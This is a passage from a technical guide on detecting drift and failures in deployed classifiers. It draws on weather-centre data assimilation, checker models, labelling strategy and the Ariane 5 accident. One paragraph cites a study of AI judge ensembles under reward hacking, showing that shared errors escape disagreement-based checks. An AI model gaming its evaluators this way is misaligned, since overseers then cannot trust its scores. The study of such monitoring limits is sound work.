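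If nobody can label the cases, the team needs evidence from a source that doesn't share the models' weaknesses, such as a direct measurement or a physical relation. A third model helps only if the team has already shown that it fails on different cases from the other two.

Weather centres face the same question with every instrument. NWP SAF's *Data alerts*, a warning service from a European programme that supports the use of satellite data in forecasting, notes that most warnings come from data problems but some come from the forecasting model. If one satellite differs from the forecast while other instruments in the same region match it, the satellite is probably at fault. If several independent instruments all give colder readings than the forecast, the forecast is probably too warm.

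ECMWF's *Atmospheric composition observations are checked automatically* explains that the centre receives too many observations for staff to rely only on checking the statistics by hand. Software raises the warnings, but in Dahoui's description of the system, scientists investigate each event's cause and likely effect before taking action.

### Restricting, rolling back or recalibrating a model

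While the team looks for the cause, it can limit the damage by restricting the model to the cases it still handles well. If errors have risen only for payments from one country, the bank can send those payments to reviewers and let the model handle the others.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the model or software. It works well if a recent update caused the problem. If the world has changed instead, the earlier version will probably do no better, because it was trained on even older data.

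Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without retraining it. For the X-ray model that moved from a hospital where 38% of patients have the condition to a clinic where 10% do, the team can correct each score in three steps:

1. Convert the score to odds. A score of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. Multiply by the clinic's odds of having the condition, divided by the hospital's. This gives 4 × (0.10/0.90) / (0.38/0.62) ≈ 0.725.
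3. Convert back to a probability, which is 0.725/1.725 ≈ 42%.

The correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't help if the model has started giving healthy patients higher scores than sick ones. That problem calls for retraining or a different model.

### Correcting a weather forecast twice a day

Feedback improves predictions if the error in one prediction changes something that later predictions depend on. Retraining changes the model's weights. Weather centres use feedback more quickly by correcting the next forecast's starting state, the estimate of current conditions such as temperature, wind and humidity.

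ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the system in use since 12 May 2026, which works in 12-hour windows, from 09:00 to 21:00 and from 21:00 to 09:00 Universal Time. A short forecast from the previous cycle predicts what each instrument should measure. The system subtracts this prediction from the measurement to get the residual, then finds the state of the atmosphere that best fits both the forecast and the observations. The next forecast starts from that state.

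For one directly measured quantity, ECMWF's formula reduces to the Kalman update:

new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K = B / (B + R).

B is the variance of the forecast's error, and R is the variance of the observation's error. K, called the gain, is the fraction of the residual that the system adds to the forecast. K is close to 1 if the observation is much more accurate than the forecast, and close to 0 if the observation is much less accurate.

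Suppose the forecast temperature is 12.0°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 degrees reads 14.5°C. Then B = 1, R = 4 and K = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The residual is 2.5 degrees, so the new estimate is

12.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 12.5°C.

Its error variance is (1 − K) × B = 0.8, lower than that of the forecast or the thermometer alone.

The next forecast starts at 12.5°C and predicts that the air will warm by 3 degrees, to 15.5°C. Because the forecasting model is imperfect, the error variance grows from 0.8 back to 1.0. If the thermometer now reads 15.0°C, the residual is −0.5 and the new estimate is 15.5 − 0.1 = 15.4°C.

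The real system applies the same idea to the whole atmosphere at once. It also has to account for errors that occur together, since a forecast that is too warm in one town is probably too warm in the next.

### Dealing with doubtful observations

Before using an observation, ECMWF compares its squared residual with the sum of the two error variances. For ordinary surface stations, it flags residuals above 3 times the combined typical error and rejects observations with residuals at least 18 times that error. In the thermometer example, the combined typical error is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.2 degrees, so the system would flag a residual above 6.7 degrees but reject the reading only if the residual reached about 40 degrees.

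That limit is very loose because a further check estimates the probability that a reading contains a gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and gives the reading less weight the higher that probability is. Suppose 1% of a station's readings contain gross errors, spread evenly over a range ten times the station's typical error. By ECMWF's formula, a reading that differs from the current estimate by 3 times the typical error keeps 81% of its weight, but one that differs by 4 times keeps only 12%.

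A reading can regain its weight if nearby observations support it. This helps in a sudden storm, when an accurate reading may be far from the forecast. Other systems with numerical outputs could treat disputed values the same way, giving them less influence instead of accepting or rejecting them outright.

### When the difference persists

Random errors average out over many cycles, but a biased instrument keeps pulling the estimate in the same direction. Suppose the true temperature is constant and the only thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. With K = 0.2, each cycle moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the wrong reading. The average residual falls from 2 degrees to 1.6, then 1.28, and after ten cycles it is about 0.2. The fault is then hard to see in the residual because the estimate itself has become about 1.8 degrees too high.

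Other instruments make such a fault easier to find. If ten accurate thermometers nearby keep the estimate close to the truth, the faulty one will continue to show a residual of nearly 2 degrees. ECMWF can then correct the instrument instead of letting it distort the forecast.

It does this automatically for many satellite instruments and some aircraft reports, using a method called variational bias correction. The system estimates a few numbers for each group of observations, such as a constant error and an error that depends on the angle of view. It updates them every cycle, together with its estimate of the state of the atmosphere.

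A setting controls how fast the correction can change. It gives the old estimate the same weight as a chosen number of new observations. Suppose that number is 900 and the current correction is zero. If 100 new readings average 1 degree too high, the estimated bias rises to about 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1 degrees. A higher setting protects the correction from a few bad readings but makes it slower to respond to a real fault.

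The correction can hide an instrument's growing error by cancelling it. ECMWF therefore monitors the size of the correction as well as the residuals. Its automatic limits are based on the last 20 days of data, and staff set other limits by hand. The hand-set limits are important for detecting slow faults, because the automatic limits gradually adjust to such faults.

### Why some observations must stay outside the correction

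Automatic correction can change accurate data to match a faulty model. Suppose the forecasting model is 1 degree too warm and a satellite is accurate. The satellite's readings are 1 degree below the forecast on average, so the system may treat the difference as a satellite error and add 1 degree to the readings. The average residual is then zero, and the altered readings appear to confirm a forecast that is still 1 degree too warm.

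Forecasting centres need trusted observations to prevent this, as Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025) explain in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations in 4D variational bias correction*. These anchor observations have little bias, and the automatic correction doesn't adjust them. In the example, an accurate weather balloon would still measure 1 degree less than the forecast, which is evidence that the error is in the model.

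The most important anchors are weather balloons and radio occultation, in which a satellite measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Neither is perfect, and ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cy50r1* explains that the centre corrects balloon readings before the main calculation begins. An anchor can therefore have its own correction, as long as the routine that adjusts satellite readings to fit the forecast can't also adjust the anchor.

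Some parts of the atmosphere have too few anchor observations. NWP SAF describes using one satellite channel without correction because it measures temperatures at a height where ECMWF's model had large seasonal biases. Any error in that channel then directly affects the estimate, but correcting the channel to match the model would have been worse.

An anchor late in the window gives stronger evidence against a model whose errors accumulate. If the model wrongly adds 0.1 degrees every hour, it is only 0.1 degrees too warm after one hour, which is hard to detect, but 1.2 degrees too warm after 12 hours. However, if the system treats the model as correct, it can fit the late reading only by lowering its estimate of the starting temperature. With a very precise reading, it could lower a correct estimate by nearly 1.2 degrees.

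Fowler and colleagues found both effects in their theory and in experiments with a highly simplified model of the atmosphere, so the size of the effects in a real forecasting system is uncertain. They also found that a standard measure of how much each observation improves forecasts is unreliable for anchors when the model is biased, so a centre that relied on it might drop the anchors, which protect all the other observations.

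The alternative is to estimate the model's own bias. ECMWF does this in the stratosphere and near the ground, and since May 2026 the estimate can vary over the day, which suits a model that is too warm by day and too cold at night. Francis (2023) explains in *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* that the method separates model bias from errors in the starting state by relying on the bias usually covering large areas, while starting errors are more local. The method also needs plentiful radio occultation data. Fowler and colleagues note that very few centres have made this approach work, because model biases are so complex.

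### Choosing which cases to label

A team that retrains a classifier needs new labels, and cases on which its models disagree are good ones to label because they are likely to be useful for training at least one of the models. Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed this method in 1992 as "query by committee".

In the running example, labelling 673 disputed cases reveals 236 of the primary model's errors, compared with about 27 for the same number of random cases. But a model trained only on disputed cases would learn nothing from the errors the two models share, so the team should also label a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

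These two kinds of label need different weights in training. If the team labels all 673 disputed cases and 100 of the 9,327 agreed ones, each labeled agreed case represents about 93 agreed cases. Without weights, disputed cases would make up 87% of the training data, although they are less than 7% of the workload. The model might then get better at unusual cases and worse at ordinary ones.

### Running the new model beside the old one

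Before replacing the primary model, the team can run a candidate model alongside it. The candidate receives the same live cases, and the system records its answers, but nobody acts on them.

When the two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. They are either both right or both wrong on the cases where they agree, so the team needs to label only the disagreements to find out which model is more accurate.

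Suppose that in one day's 10,000 cases, the current model alone is wrong on 200, the candidate alone is wrong on 150, and both are wrong on another 200. Labelling the 350 disagreements takes 29 hours, while labelling every case would take 833. The candidate makes 50 fewer errors. If the two models were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a difference of about 19 (√350), so the candidate is probably better. The team still needs to label a random sample of the cases where the models agree before it can estimate the actual error rates, which are 4% for the current model and 3.5% for the candidate.

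A good result from one day may not last, so the trial should cover weekends, paydays and other predictable changes. The trial can't show how people will respond to the candidate model's answers, or whether acting on them will change the outcomes. After the trial, the team can give the candidate a small share of the live cases and keep the old model ready in case they need to switch back.

ECMWF runs similar trials for new sources of data, which it monitors before allowing them to influence forecasts. ECMWF reports that it began monitoring the EarthCARE satellite's radar on 3 February 2026. It started using the data on 10 June, according to the ECMWF Newsletter's *New observations April – June* (2026). Monitoring needs to continue after a trial because data that pass can still change. The Arctic Weather Satellite had a much shorter period of passive monitoring, from 2 to 10 July 2025. ECMWF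 removed its data on 23 October after an unexpected shift in their biases and restored them on 3 November.

The centre also kept a replacement available. When data from the Japanese satellite Himawari-9 stopped in October 2025, it switched to the older Himawari-8. Himawari-9's data returned on 26 November, but ECMWF waited another week before using them again.

### When retraining is worth the cost

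Retraining saves money if the errors it prevents would cost more than the retraining itself. Suppose the primary model makes 460 extra errors a day at an average cost of $2 each. Retraining, including labels and a parallel trial, costs $40,000 and would prevent 80% of the extra errors. It would save 0.8 × 460 × $2 = $736 a day and pay for itself in about 54 days. If the extra errors come from a marketing campaign that will end in three weeks, the team should restrict the model's use and wait. If the model makes only 20 extra errors a day, retraining would take more than three years to pay for itself.

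A team deciding whether to retrain should count the work of updating the checker as well as the main model. According to CSIRO's pattern catalogue, development effort grows in proportion to the number of models. The team also needs enough recent data, since a model trained on a few hundred cases from the new conditions may be less accurate than the one it replaces.

Automatic retraining alarms don't settle this question. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) presents two detectors that recommend retraining without new labels. In tests on wireless networks, they detected drift with F1 scores between 0.80 and 1.00. The first detector calculates an "expected utility score", but this is the average difference between two sets of F1 scores and includes no costs. Both detectors leave the retraining itself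 to the operator.

### How retraining can ruin the check

The greatest danger is that retraining makes the primary model and the checker more alike. Suppose the team retrains both on the same new data. Their daily errors fall from 400 and 600 to 300 each, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Cases per day (rounded) | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
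| Primary model's errors | 400 | 300 |
| Checker's errors | 600 | 300 |
| Disagreements | 673 | 175 |
| Primary model's errors exposed | 236 | 87 |
| Joint errors | 164 | 213 |

Assuming reviewers correct every error they see, the update has made the system as a whole less accurate, even though both models are more accurate and the reviewers have much less to do. The check now exposes only 29% of the primary model's errors, down from 59%, and 49 more errors a day get through without a disagreement.

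Training one model on the other's outputs is worse. If the checker learns to repeat 90% of the primary model's 400 errors, comparing the two will expose only 40. The first detector proposed by Tziouvaras and colleagues has a related weakness. It trains a second classifier on the new cases on which the monitored model is most confident, treating that model's answers as correct. It recommends retraining if the second classifier's scores differ enough from its scores on the old data. If the monitored model is confidently wrong in a consistent way, the second classifier may learn those wrong answers easily, and the detector may not raise an alarm.

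A less obvious form of the same mistake is treating every answer the two models agree on as a correct label. The 164 joint errors are less than 2% of those answers, but training on them would reinforce the errors in both models.

### Keeping the checker different

The simplest precaution is never to update both models at once. The team can retrain the primary model first and compare it with the old checker. If conditions have changed, the old checker will raise more false alarms, so it will eventually need retraining too. It should then be trained on cases labelled by different people and, if possible, on data from a different sensor or set of inputs. Splitting one dataset in half is weaker protection because both halves contain the same kinds of labelling mistake and lack the same kinds of case.

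After each update, the team should repeat the independence test on fresh labelled cases and record the share of the primary model's errors that the checker detects.

The team also needs a fixed test set that it never uses for training. Running every version of the model on this set shows whether an update has broken something that used to work. It can also reveal faults in the surrounding software, because an unchanged deterministic model should give the same answers every time.

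A fixed test set becomes outdated when the right answers change, and a team that uses it to choose among dozens of candidates will eventually pick one that suits those particular cases. The team should therefore also use a recent random sample with trusted labels. As with the weather centres' anchors, no process should adjust either set's labels to match the models.

### Testing the checker with deliberate errors

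If a checker hasn't raised an alarm for months, the model may be healthy, or the checker may have stopped working. Engineers can test the checker by inserting known errors into a test copy of the system and counting how many it detects.

Suppose engineers test the alarm by reversing the primary model's answers on 200 cases it got right. In the running example, the checker is right on about 95% of such cases, so it will expose about 191 of the 200 errors. This confirms that the comparison and the alarm work, but it greatly overstates the protection against real errors. The checker exposes only 59% of those, because they tend to occur on cases that are hard for both models.

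A more realistic test corrupts the inputs before either model receives them. Engineers could set some activity counts to zero, blur images or replay the records from a past failure. If both models use the corrupted input, they may make the same mistake. The test would then reveal a common cause of failure that a test with reversed answers would not.

Leroy and Rodwell (2013) describe a test of this kind in weather forecasting. They deliberately changed how the forecasting model mixed air vertically, which moved water vapour to different heights. In comparisons with satellite humidity sensors, this fault looked like an error in calculating what the sensors should measure. Radio occultation, which relies on different physics and which ECMWF used without bias correction, revealed the change at a height of 12 km. The humidity sensors had detected a difference, but only radio occultation helped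 identify its cause.

Even if the checker catches all 60 inserted errors, it could still miss up to about 5% of errors of that kind, at 95% confidence. Engineers can test reviewers in the same way by mixing cases with known answers into their queue. If reviewers decide only 80% of these cases correctly, the 5% error rate assumed for disputed payments is too low, and hiring more reviewers to clear the queue faster won't make their decisions more accurate.

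## Where changing conditions defeat the checks

Every check compares current inputs with past inputs, one model with another, or predictions with outcomes. It misses a change in conditions that affects neither side of the comparison, or both sides in the same way.

### When the right answer changes

Suppose the primary model and the checker in the running example have an error correlation of φ = 0.3, and the right answer later flips between "yes" and "no" in a random 5% of cases while the inputs stay the same. This might happen with a bank's payments if a new rule reclassified some as fraud and cleared others.

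The models and their inputs haven't changed, so the models give the same answers as before. But when the correct answer to a yes/no question flips, every right answer becomes wrong and vice versa. A case that only the primary model got wrong becomes an error by the checker alone, and a case that both got right becomes a joint error.

Let f be the share of cases that flip. Before the change, let a be the share that only the primary model got wrong, b the share that only the checker got wrong, j the share that both got wrong and r the share that both got right. The new shares are

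only the primary model wrong: (1 − f)a + fb

only the checker wrong: (1 − f)b + fa

both wrong: (1 − f)j + fr

both right: (1 − f)r + fj.

The disagreement rate is the sum of the first two lines, a + b. The f cancels out, so the rate stays the same however many answers flip.

| Cases per day (rounded) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only primary model wrong | 236 | 246 |
| Only checker wrong | 436 | 426 |
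| Both models wrong | 164 | 614 |
| Both models right | 9,164 | 8,714 |
| Disagreements | 673 | 673 |
| Primary model's errors | 400 | 860 |
| Primary model's errors exposed | 59% | 29% |

The primary model's error rate rises from 4% to 8.6%, and 450 of the 460 extra errors are joint errors. Even if reviewers labeled every disputed case, they would find only about ten more of the primary model's errors a day, which is less than the normal daily variation.

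Monitoring the inputs doesn't help either, because they haven't changed. Anything else that a program calculates from the inputs and the models alone, such as average confidence, also stays the same, so a more sensitive test wouldn't help. The proofs for D3M in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* exclude such changes by assumption. Detecting this change requires outcomes. If they are available immediately, the CUSUM chart described earlier would detect it in about two days.

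In practice, the inputs often change at the same time. Fraudsters who find a new trick may also make more payments at night, which an input monitor might detect. But the size of the input change doesn't indicate how much accuracy has fallen.

### A simulated test of label-free monitors

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (May 2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, created this kind of drift deliberately to find out whether common monitors would detect it. They started with a survey about mental health in technology workplaces and trained a classifier to predict whether a person had sought treatment. The simulation then had three steps:

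1. They fitted a causal model to the survey, which is a set of equations that generate each answer from the answers that influence it. This let them create artificial respondents, for whom the classifier worked about as well as for real ones.
2. They gradually weakened one link, between how much a person's condition interferes with work and whether that person seeks treatment. The link lost half its strength over 20 steps, as if people increasingly chose to treat themselves. The equations for the classifier's inputs stayed the same.
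3. At each step, they generated 500 new respondents and ran the monitors.

The classifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are right, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, below the 0.70 that the researchers had set as the lowest acceptable value. Precision was consistently below that minimum once the link had weakened by about 35%, although this point ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated simulations.

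None of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. One, which compressed the inputs and measured how well it could reconstruct them, never raised an alarm. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests found no change in the classifier's three most important inputs.

A third monitor used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and raised an alarm if any of 22 inputs exceeded a threshold. It raised alarms at 14 of the 21 points tested, first when the link had weakened by only 5%. Since the inputs' true distributions never changed, these alarms reflected sampling noise or small flaws in the artificial data. The paper calls the alarms sporadic and states elsewhere that no label-free detector raised one. But a monitor that raises an alarm two-thirds of the time is useless as a warning, even if some of its alarms coincide with a failing model.

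Another apparent detection, with p = 0.004 at step 12, came from a test on the share of respondents who had sought treatment. This test requires labels. The results for this share and for the weakened input include 42 such tests, and a p-value that low would appear by chance in about one in six sets of that size. The sample at step 12 happened to contain fewer people who had sought treatment, which also helps explain why precision was lowest there, at 0.64.

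A second model would not have helped detect the decline. The researchers also trained a random forest, a different type of classifier, and its precision fell in much the same way. They didn't measure how often the two models disagreed, but two fixed models that receive the same mix of inputs will keep disagreeing at the same rate, apart from chance, even if the correct answers for those inputs change.

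### How late labels delay the alarm

Lafrance and colleagues also tested a monitor that uses labels and raises an alarm when precision falls more than five percentage points below its starting value. They assumed 300 cases a day, so the 20 steps cover about 33 days.

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | None during the simulation |
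| One year | None during the simulation |

The last two results partly reflect the length of the simulation. With a one-month delay, the alarm from step 6 would arrive at step 24, about a week after the simulation ended. The alarm at step 6 was also partly luck, since precision recovered at step 7 and the alarm didn't sound continuously until step 10.

The researchers propose running such simulations before deployment to find out which relations a model depends on. They weakened the relations for five important inputs, and only weakening the one for interference with work lowered precision below 0.70. A team that knows this can collect labels where a change would do the most harm. The method can't detect drift in live data, though, and it only covers changes that someone has thought to simulate.

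### When unfamiliar cases mislead every model

Covariate shift changes the inputs, so an input monitor has a good chance of detecting it. Comparing models is less reliable, because the models may all make the same mistake on the new inputs.

Suppose a new kind of case replaces 500 of the 10,000 daily cases in the running example, and both models get all 500 wrong. On the other 9,500, they perform as before. The primary model now makes 380 + 500 = 880 errors a day, more than twice as many as before. But the models disagree only on the familiar cases, so disagreements fall from 673 to about 639, which would look like a slight improvement to anyone watching the disagreement rate.

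*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why disagreement between models doesn't reveal errors they all share. The paper studies groups of AI judges that score another model's answers, but the mathematics applies to any numerical predictions. Each model's error is the sum of c, which all the models share, and u, which is its own. Disagreement measures how far each model's prediction is from the group's average. The average also contains c, so subtracting the average removes c completely.

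Suppose three models forecast the same quantity, and their own errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 units. At first, the shared error has a standard deviation of 1, so the mean squared error of the average forecast is

1² + 2²/3 ≈ 2.3.

If a shift raises the standard deviation of the shared error to 6, this becomes

6² + 2²/3 ≈ 37.3,

which is 16 times as large. The models are still exactly as far apart as before. The paper concludes that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify a shared error that varies from answer to answer. It takes an external reference, such as a trusted label, or extra assumptions about the errors.

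An ensemble can lose much of its accuracy when conditions change. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images was right 94.7% of the time on one collection of images and 50% on another. The second collection had only 80 images, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 61%, but even 61% would be a severe drop.

The best single detector on the first collection had an AUC of 0.996, almost perfect. On the second collection, its AUC was 0.456, no better than guessing. A team choosing a detector by testing candidates on the first collection would have picked this one. The researchers found no sign that combining the detectors protected against the shift. They had first concluded that combining them made matters worse, but withdrew that claim because 80 images were too few to tell.

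*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested three classifiers that vote on the condition of a machine's bearings. When the machine ran under conditions absent from the training data, the system was wrong on about 59% of cases. All three classifiers agreed on only 28% of cases, and 29% of those answers were wrong. When just two agreed, 73% of answers were wrong.

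Such a high rate of disagreement would probably have warned the operators that conditions had changed. Disagreement was much less useful for deciding which answers to trust, because a factory that reviewed only the split votes would have accepted 475 wrong answers among the 1,655 unanimous ones.

Unfamiliar data can also make models differ more in accuracy. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on familiar images and 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on sketches of the same kinds of object. Models with different accuracies must disagree on some cases, so a rising disagreement rate is worth investigating, but a steady rate is not evidence that the models are performing well.

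### Different training data may not be enough

Training the checker on separate data should make it more likely to react differently to unfamiliar cases. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found that this also depends on how training is done. They trained two copies of an untrained network, with the same starting weights, on different parts of the data.

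Sometimes the two trained networks ended up in the same "basin", meaning that gradually changing one network's weights into the other's never produces a network that performs much worse. This was more likely with large batches of training examples and with small learning rates, which change the weights only slightly at each step.

Networks from the same basin had higher "wrong agreement", the share of cases on which two models give the same wrong answer.

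An engineer who trains a checker on new data should also start it from different random weights than the main model, because fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model may leave them too similar even if the new data differ. Measuring how often the two models agree on a wrong answer in a sample of unusual cases will show whether this has happened.

Deliberate attacks are a further risk, since inputs crafted to mislead one model can mislead others too.

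### The Ariane 5 accident

Redundant units can also fail together when engineers move a proven design into new conditions. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), traced the accident to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement.

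The two units had identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the other. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The failure had four stages:

1. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion into an integer. On Ariane 5's flight path, the number was too large for the integer format.
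2. This caused a software error. Engineers had protected four of the seven conversions at risk from such errors, but not this one, because they believed the number would stay well within its limits.
3. Each unit shut down, as its specification required after any error.
4. The standby unit stopped first, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to when the active one stopped. The rocket then veered off course.

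According to the board, the shutdown rule came from the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If one unit breaks at random, it makes sense to shut it down and use the other. But both units had the same design fault, so the rule shut down two physically healthy units.

The calculation that failed was unnecessary. It was part of a function that aligns the units before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, letting this function run briefly after flight mode began made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers had kept the function because it worked on Ariane 4.

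Nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's planned flight path. The simulated flights used other software in their place. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that feeding simulated flight signals to the real units on the ground would have exposed the fault. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete system tests with realistic inputs, and for sensors to keep sending their best available data instead of stopping.

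The units at least reported an error. Two learned models given unfamiliar inputs would probably have returned numbers that looked valid. The test the board wanted also applies to learned models. Before using a model in a new hospital or country, a team can run the model and its checker on recorded cases from there and compare their answers with the known outcomes.

### A shared sensor or data feed

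Two very different models can fail together if they receive the same bad data. Suppose two models forecast a town's heating demand from one thermometer. At temperature T, the first predicts 100 − 3T megawatts and the second predicts 98 − 2.8T. At 0°C, their forecasts are 100 and 98. If the thermometer sticks at 10°C when the temperature is actually 0°C, both models forecast 70. Their forecasts agree more closely than before, but both are about 30 megawatts too low.

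A range check would not detect the fault, because 10°C is a normal temperature. A test for readings that stay exactly the same for hours would detect it, and so would a second thermometer, as long as the same fault doesn't affect both.

Several sensors of the same kind can fail for the same reason. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, French investigators said that ice had blocked the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and that the crew didn't know.

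The outcome check can share a feed too. Suppose the bank's software records every payment as honest unless a fraud report arrives. If a fault stops the reports, the primary model's 200 missed frauds a day will count as correct answers, and its measured accuracy will rise. The team should count the reports that arrive each day and investigate a sudden drop.

To find such weaknesses, an auditor can trace each model's inputs, and the outcomes, back to where they were first recorded. Any sensor, database or conversion program that appears on more than one path is a possible common cause. If separate feeds for all the checker's inputs would cost too much, separating the one or two most important inputs is a reasonable compromise.

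### Slow drift and a moving baseline

Comparing predictions with outcomes can also fail if the baseline gets worse along with the model. Suppose the primary model's error rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The team scores all 70,000 cases each week, so chance moves the measured rate by only about 0.1 points. An alarm sounds if the rate is more than one point above the average of the previous eight weeks. That average rises with the error rate and stays only about 0.45 points below it, so the alarm is unlikely to sound.

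Those eight weeks are between one and eight weeks old, or 4.5 weeks on average. Their average error rate is therefore 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 points below the current one. The gap never gets larger, because the average rises as fast as the error rate, so the alarm never sounds. After a year, the error rate has risen by 5.2 points to 9.2%, and the model has made about 96,000 more errors than it would have made at 4%.

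If the error rate rises by s points a week and the baseline is the average of the previous n weeks, the gap settles at

s(n + 1)/2.

With an eight-week average and a tolerance of one point, the alarm would miss any steady rise of up to 0.22 points a week, which can add up to more than 11 points a year. A longer average detects slow drift better, and a fixed reference works better than either.

| Baseline | Largest gap in the first year | First alarm |
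|---|---|---|
| Previous 8 weeks | 0.45 points | Never |
| Previous 20 weeks | 1.05 points | Week 17 |
| Fixed at 4% | 5.2 points | Week 11 |

With the fixed reference, the model would make about 4,600 extra errors before the alarm.

Moving baselines are popular because they adjust to seasons and other expected changes. A team can use one alongside the fixed reference but shouldn't reset that reference to the current error rate after every alarm, because that would make it a moving baseline too.

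Model updates can have the same effect. Suppose a team accepts a new version if its error rate is no more than 0.3 points above the previous version's. Ten updates could then add three points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the one the organisation originally approved would prevent this.

Input monitors have the same weakness. If they compare this week's customers with last month's, the customer base can change completely over a few years without triggering an alarm.

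### When harmless changes raise too many alarms

The opposite failure is an alarm that sounds so often that people stop responding. A monitor that tests 22 inputs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will raise at least one on

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

of occasions if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 22, so that each test has a chance of about 0.23%, brings the total back to about 5%. Each test then needs a larger change before it raises an alarm.

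Large samples cause a different problem, because they reveal real changes too small to matter. Suppose the average age of 10,000 daily customers rises from 40.0 to 40.6, with a standard deviation of 12 years. The difference is about 3.5 times what chance would typically produce, so a statistical test will detect it, but it is unlikely to make a fraud model noticeably worse.

Even a monitor that detects every harmful change may not be worth having. Suppose harmful changes occur twice a year, and the monitor also raises a false alarm on one day in ten. The team will get about 36 false alarms a year and two real ones. If staff investigate for a few months and find nothing, they may start closing alarms unread, including the next real one.

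One solution is to collect labels when the inputs change, rather than assume that the model has failed. In the running example, 200 randomly chosen cases would contain about eight of the primary model's errors if the change was harmless and about 17 if the error rate had risen to 8.6%. Labelling the 200 cases takes about 17 hours. Dolin and colleagues use two tests in the same order, and if performance has fallen, they also have the hospital look for the groups of patients affected and collect more labels from them.

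Another solution is to monitor how the model uses its inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each input contributes to the predictions on old and new data. For example, if customers' ages change but the model ignores age, the contributions stay the same and no alarm sounds. This should reduce alarms about harmless changes, but like other label-free methods, it can't detect when the right answers change and the inputs don't.

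Predictable changes need less investigation. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu, which becomes more common every winter. Comparing this January with previous Januaries prevents an alarm every winter, but the team should keep at least one early year as a fixed reference so that it can detect slow drift.

### Which check detects which change

The table assumes that the outcome check uses a fixed reference and a tolerance, except in the row on slow drift.

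| Change | Input monitoring | Comparing models | Comparing with outcomes | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answers change but the inputs don't | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it once outcomes arrive | Label random cases, including those on which the models agree |
| Unfamiliar cases on which the models differ | Usually detects it | Detects it | Detects it once outcomes arrive | Send disputed cases to reviewers |
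| Unfamiliar cases on which the models make the same mistake | Usually detects it | Misses it, and disagreements may fall | Detects it once outcomes arrive | Test both models on unusual cases, and restrict use to familiar ones |
| A shared sensor or feed fails | Detects impossible or frozen values but can miss plausible ones | Usually misses it | Detects it unless the outcomes use the same feed | Give the checker a separate source for key inputs |
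| Slow drift | Misses it if the baseline moves | Misses it if the baseline moves or the models share the new errors | Misses it if the baseline moves | Keep a fixed reference, and compare each new version with the approved one |
| Harmless change in the inputs | Raises an unnecessary alarm | May raise an unnecessary alarm | Rarely raises an alarm | Label a sample before changing the model |
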